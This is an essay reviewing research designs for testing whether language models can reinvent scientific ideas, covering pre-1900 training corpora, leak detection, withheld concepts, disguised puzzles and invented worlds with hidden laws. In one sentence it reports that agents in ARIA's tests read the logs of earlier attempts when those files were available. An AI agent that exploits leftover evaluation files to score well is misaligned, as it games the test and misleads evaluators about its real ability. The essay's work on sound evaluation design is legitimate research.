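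Some later knowledge also got into the training data. Hla's description of a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, says that the standard 22-billion-token model was trained on some text from after 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, Hla built his physics reasoning models from a model with extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Planck introduced his packets of energy in December 1900, so those texts may have discussed them. This makes the answer about light much weaker evidence, at least for the versions with that training. Hla also trained a sister model, *GPT-1905*, on about 40 billion tokens of text. Its training deliberately covered Planck's early work, so a test on relativity would be fairer for it than one on energy packets.

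### Talkie and the problem of leaks

A larger model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose testing models like this on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Turing's paper of 1936. They raise Hassabis's question about relativity but don't try to answer it. Talkie couldn't be used to answer it because its training data are too recent.

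Researchers tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could write programs in Python, a modern programming language. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than similar models trained on the web, though larger ones did better. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of how to undo an operation, but it is far from inventing a new field.

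Keeping later knowledge out of the training data was hard. Old books can have modern introductions, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out anachronisms, but Talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A 20-token sentence that revealed a discovery would be one 13-billionth of Talkie's training data, so nobody could find such sentences by hand.

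Researchers therefore look for signs of leaks in what a model knows. One way is to measure the probability it assigns to the words in descriptions of events from different years. Talkie assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, as expected. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, shows why this test isn't enough. Probabilities also fell for a model whose training collection included the work used in the test. The drop shows that a model was trained on less text about later years, but it doesn't rule out that the model was trained on some.

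Another way to check for leaks is to ask the model direct questions about dated events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) did this with 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but the test works only if the model can remember what it has read. Suppose 10% of 500 later events have leaked into the training data, and the model can recall just 2% of the events in that data. It would be expected to answer only one question about the later events correctly (500 × 0.1 × 0.02), which the testers might attribute to luck.

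Testers could measure how well their method detects leaks by planting one. They could train a second copy of the model with ten extra sentences about a minor later discovery and check whether the method finds the leak. If it doesn't, finding no leak in the original model would be weak evidence that there was none.

Old text is also scarce and in poor condition. Computers have to read it from scanned pages, and ordinary scanning software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on the software's output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on copies typed by people. Simple corrections raised this to 70%. Newer software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would spoil the experiment.

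Talkie's knowledge of its own period seems patchy as a result. On questions about period knowledge in *Chronologic* (2026), the conversational version scored 22.6, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. The basic version of Talkie did best of all the models when judged by the probabilities it gave to possible answers, so it may have learned more than it can express. But anyone trying to discover relativity in 1906 would have needed to explain and use the physics of the time.

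A shortage of text doesn't completely excuse these models. Someone who read for four hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 440 million words in 20 years, less than 3% of Hla's corpus. Einstein had probably read less than that by 1905. He had also lived in a physical world and talked to other physicists, but by Chollet's measure, a system that needs much more experience to reach the same result is less intelligent.

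### Removing one idea

The commenter suggested removing a field from the training data, which would leave almost all modern text. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tried this on a small scale by withholding the number zero. They trained language models on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, in which no term or answer was zero, though the digit 0 could appear in answers such as 10. The models then had to solve sums like 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

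None of the models learned to use zero without examples, including some that had first learned English from text without arithmetic. When Zeng and colleagues added 64 examples of sums containing zero, the model that had learned English got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Models that had not learned English needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. This fits Carey's view that language helps children acquire the concept of number.

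Zeng and colleagues also removed the other digits one at a time. The models performed best without middle digits, such as 4 and 5, and worst without 0 or 9. They may have interpolated, since 5, unlike 0, has neighbours on both sides. In support of this, the middle digits resembled more of the other digits in the models' internal representations than 0 and 9 did.

Still, failing to discover zero is weak evidence that a mind lacks general intelligence. The Babylonians used a mark for an empty place in a number without treating zero as a number itself. Zeng and colleagues note that Brahmagupta formally defined zero in 628, more than 2,400 years after the Babylonian system appeared. Their models were also small, with at most a billion parameters, and had to answer without first working through the problem.

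Removing complexity theory from a large model's training data would be much harder than removing one number. Cryptographers rely on the theory to choose codes that would take too long to break, and economists use it to explain why some markets are hard to analyse. The AI could piece much of the theory together from discussions of these uses if developers left them in, but taking them out would also remove some of the problems that could lead it to reinvent the theory.

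### Discoveries newer than the model

Testers don't need to train a new model if they use discoveries made after an existing model's training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on 30 papers, treating those published after a model's cutoff as new to it, and found that the agents struggled with those. This is Ruthenis's test with a short interval between the model's cutoff and the discoveries, and he would expect a model to pass much of it by interpolation.

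Work on recent findings gives his worry some support. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, place discoveries between statements that are obvious from the data and statements that are no more likely to be true than an arbitrary guess. If the statements a model proposes in this middle region each have a probability γ of being true, then on average:

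discoveries / false claims = γ / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0.5, the model makes one false claim for every discovery, and when γ is 0.1, it makes nine. A tester who reports only the successes therefore leaves out important information about how often the model is wrong.

Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that the number of discoveries a model can make depends on the number of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. They base this on a method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds and 20 of them belonged to species she saw only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a model's training data, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. A well-calibrated model assigns some probability to these missing facts, so it will propose some of them.

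Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and DNA changes with particular effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's training cutoff. Models consistently made more discoveries when their training data contained more one-off facts. The discoveries may well be useful, but each was a new formula or sequence in a familiar format, so the models didn't have to invent a concept.

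### Disguised discoveries

Another approach is to leave the discoveries in the training data and disguise the question. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their field. A model then has to reconstruct the solution, ideally without recognizing the original discovery. This method costs little and works with the best current models, but nobody can be sure that the disguise is good enough.

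Hiding the real names in a test can change how well a model does. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, drawn from three historical cases and two invented ones, and asked which explanation reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names but 48% with made-up ones, when guessing would give 50%. It seems to have remembered the famous cases without being able to judge them.

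The model still chose correctly every time between Einstein and Lorentz, even when the names were disguised. It might have understood the case or recognised it despite the disguise. The results also suggest a weakness in Hla's kind of test, because a model that can't recognise a reinterpretation without its usual name would be a poor judge of whether another model has made one.

### Invented worlds with hidden laws

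A discovery about a newly invented world can't have leaked into the training data. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built five such worlds, loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each has about five laws that don't hold on Earth. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes how a group of AI agents called Albert investigates these worlds. One agent proposes hypotheses, another decides which to test, and a third uses the world's simulated instruments. They have up to 24 hours to submit a theory.

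The results varied a lot between worlds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. Gemini found every causal relationship in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

ARIA's scoring is generous in two ways. It uses the best of three attempts in each world, so a model with a 1 in 3 chance of finding all the laws on each attempt would get full marks about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). It also doesn't subtract points for false laws, so a model can gain by guessing. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and would like to penalise false claims in future. They also had to stop agents from reading the logs of earlier attempts, because some agents did so when the files were available.

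A later benchmark, described in *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), instead scores agents on their predictions about 80 generated systems in 20 domains. In one, two animal populations that seem to compete each live on a hidden resource that the other uses up, and the agent isn't told that either resource exists. The agent has a limited budget for experiments and has to write a model of the system as a short program. It passes only if the program predicts what happens in new conditions, after interventions and over much longer periods.

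OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other models solved between 17 and 24. More data alone would not have prevented most of the failures. In 268 of 490 failed attempts, the agent had enough data for the correct program to pass but did not come up with that program. Agents also tended to choose changes that fitted their existing data better, even when those changes made predictions worse.

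Ji and colleagues then tested whether a mechanism learned in one system helped with another. Agents that had a correct program for the first system solved a related one in 15 of 42 attempts, or 36%. Agents without one succeeded in 5 of 64, or 8%. When the second system didn't contain the shared mechanism, hardly any agents in either group succeeded. This is a modest example of what scientists do when they apply the same law to enzymes and predators.

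These results are good evidence that current models can infer hidden causes in unfamiliar systems, and so can do more than recall what they have read. They don't show that the models can invent a new kind of concept, because Ji and colleagues supply the language for the programs, and it can express every correct answer. An agent has to work out that a hidden resource exists, but the idea of a hidden resource is not new. Maxwell had no guarantee that the ideas he started with, such as fluids and gears, would be enough to describe electromagnetism.

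### How the designs compare

| Design | How the answer could leak | What the model learns from | What the question gives away | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cutoff (Hla, Levine and colleagues) | Wrong dates, modern introductions | Scarce, badly scanned text | Which observations matter | Compare with history, though judges may favour familiar words |
| One idea removed (Zeng and colleagues) | Traces in other subjects | Most modern text | Which problems matter | Easy for arithmetic, hard for a whole field |
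| Recent findings (*InquiTree*, Uzunoglu and colleagues) | Wrong cutoff dates, early drafts | All modern text | The kind of answer | Compare with published results |
| Disguise (Mishra and colleagues) | The model may recognise the puzzle | All modern text | Much of the structure | Compare with the known solution |
| Invented worlds (Rowstron and Chadha, Ji and colleagues) | Old logs, published details | All modern text and new experiments | The instruments and sometimes the language | Count laws or test predictions |

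Historical tests are the best match for the argument from science because they use the discoveries that impress us in people. They are also the hardest to run well. An earlier cutoff for the training text removes more leaks of the discovery but leaves less to learn from, so the model may fail because it is too weak to understand the question. Invented worlds avoid this problem, but their designers must think of the laws first, which makes it hard to test for a concept that nobody has had.

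### Results that would change people's minds

The failure of Hla's model to work out relativity should change hardly anyone's mind, because everyone in this debate could have predicted it. A model of that size can't reason well even about ordinary physics. Failure would be more informative if the model could pass a university examination in the physics of its own period.

Ruthenis should change his mind about testing if a model invents a modest but new concept and still fails at anything like relativity, because that would show there is a useful test between his two extremes. His view would gain some support if increasingly large models failed at every level for a long time and then suddenly passed several. Such a jump should surprise his questioner, who expects abilities to grow fairly continuously. A gradual rise in scores would count against Ruthenis's idea that general intelligence is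 all or nothing, although a sharp threshold could be hard to see, as with the mind whose *r* passes 1.

A single model with a 1906 training cutoff would refute Zahavy if it proposed the equivalence of gravity and acceleration as a principle without hints from the testers. Wolf would also want the model to decide for itself that Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing. Chen and colleagues could keep their view even if every model failed, because they don't think general intelligence requires revolutionary discoveries.

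The same tests could help show how much science depends on culture. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model trained on data up to 1904 could share results and criticise each other, while another 1,000 worked alone with the same total computing time. If only the community found special relativity, that would support Henrich's view that innovation comes from groups. If some of the isolated copies did just as well, individual ability would look more important.

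A machine's success could weaken the argument that scientific ability is evidence of general intelligence in humans. If a model rediscovered relativity but couldn't learn a simple new game or plan a journey, we would have found a narrow mind that can do great science. Science without general intelligence would then be more likely than we thought, so Einstein's achievements would be weaker evidence that his mind was general.

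### A graded series

A single test on relativity would tell us little if the machine failed, for the same reason that a missing Nobel Prize tells us little about a person. Ruthenis's missing middle could instead be a series of discoveries that require increasingly unfamiliar ideas. For physics and chemistry it might include these:

| What the machine has to supply | Discovery | Last year of training data |
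|---|---|---|
| A formula that fits a few numbers | Balmer's formula for the light from hydrogen | 1884 |
| An unknown thing of a familiar kind | Argon | 1893 |
| A principle that changes what known equations mean | Special relativity | 1904 |
| A new framework | General relativity | 1906 |

In the first task, the machine would get four wavelengths of light from hydrogen: 656.3, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.2 nanometres. Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found that they all fit one formula:

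wavelength = 364.6 × *n*² / (*n*² − 4), where *n* is 3, 4, 5 or 6

In the second task, the machine would start from the finding that nitrogen from the air is about half a percent denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds. Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay traced the difference to an unknown gas. A program like BACON might manage the first task if it had suitable rules, but the second requires a hypothesis about something unseen.

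Each grade would need many discoveries. Suppose competent scientists succeed on 30% of the tasks in some grade. A machine with the same ability would fail all of 20 independent tasks less than 0.1% of the time (0.7^20), so 20 failures would be strong evidence that the machine was worse than the scientists. In a grade where even good scientists rarely succeed, 20 failures would be only weak evidence of this.

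The testers should also vary how much help they give. For special relativity, they might first ask only which parts of physics seem unsatisfactory. If that failed, they could point out that experiments hadn't detected any motion through the ether, and finally tell the machine to assume that everyone measures the same speed of light. Reporting how much help the machine needed would be more useful than reporting a pass or fail, because a machine that needs only the first question has done much more than one that has to be given the assumption about light.

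Some tasks should have answers that require no new theory. By the 1830s astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't following its predicted orbit. Some correctly blamed an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune in 1846. The same explanation failed for Mercury's orbit, which took a new theory of gravity to explain. A machine that always proposes a new theory would get Mercury right and Uranus wrong. Including both would make it harder to score well by always giving the same kind of answer.

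The most difficult part is finding a human baseline, since every physicist has heard of relativity. For the easier grades, testers could use students who haven't studied the subject. Many people who are good at mathematics have never seen Balmer's formula and could spend a week trying to find it from the four numbers he used. For the hardest grades, the best baseline is history. The world had perhaps a thousand academic physicists in 1900, and only a handful came close to special relativity in the next five years, though most of the thousand weren't working on the problem.

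Scientists and machines could investigate the same unfamiliar, invented worlds with the same instruments, budget and time, and neither would know the answers in advance. If a machine matched the scientists there, its failure on a historical task would be more likely to reflect the difficulty of the task or the poor quality of the old text. Human teams should be able to use notebooks and computers and talk to each other, as scientists normally do. The tests should also include people who aren't scientists, since Ruthenis's claim is about nearly all humans.
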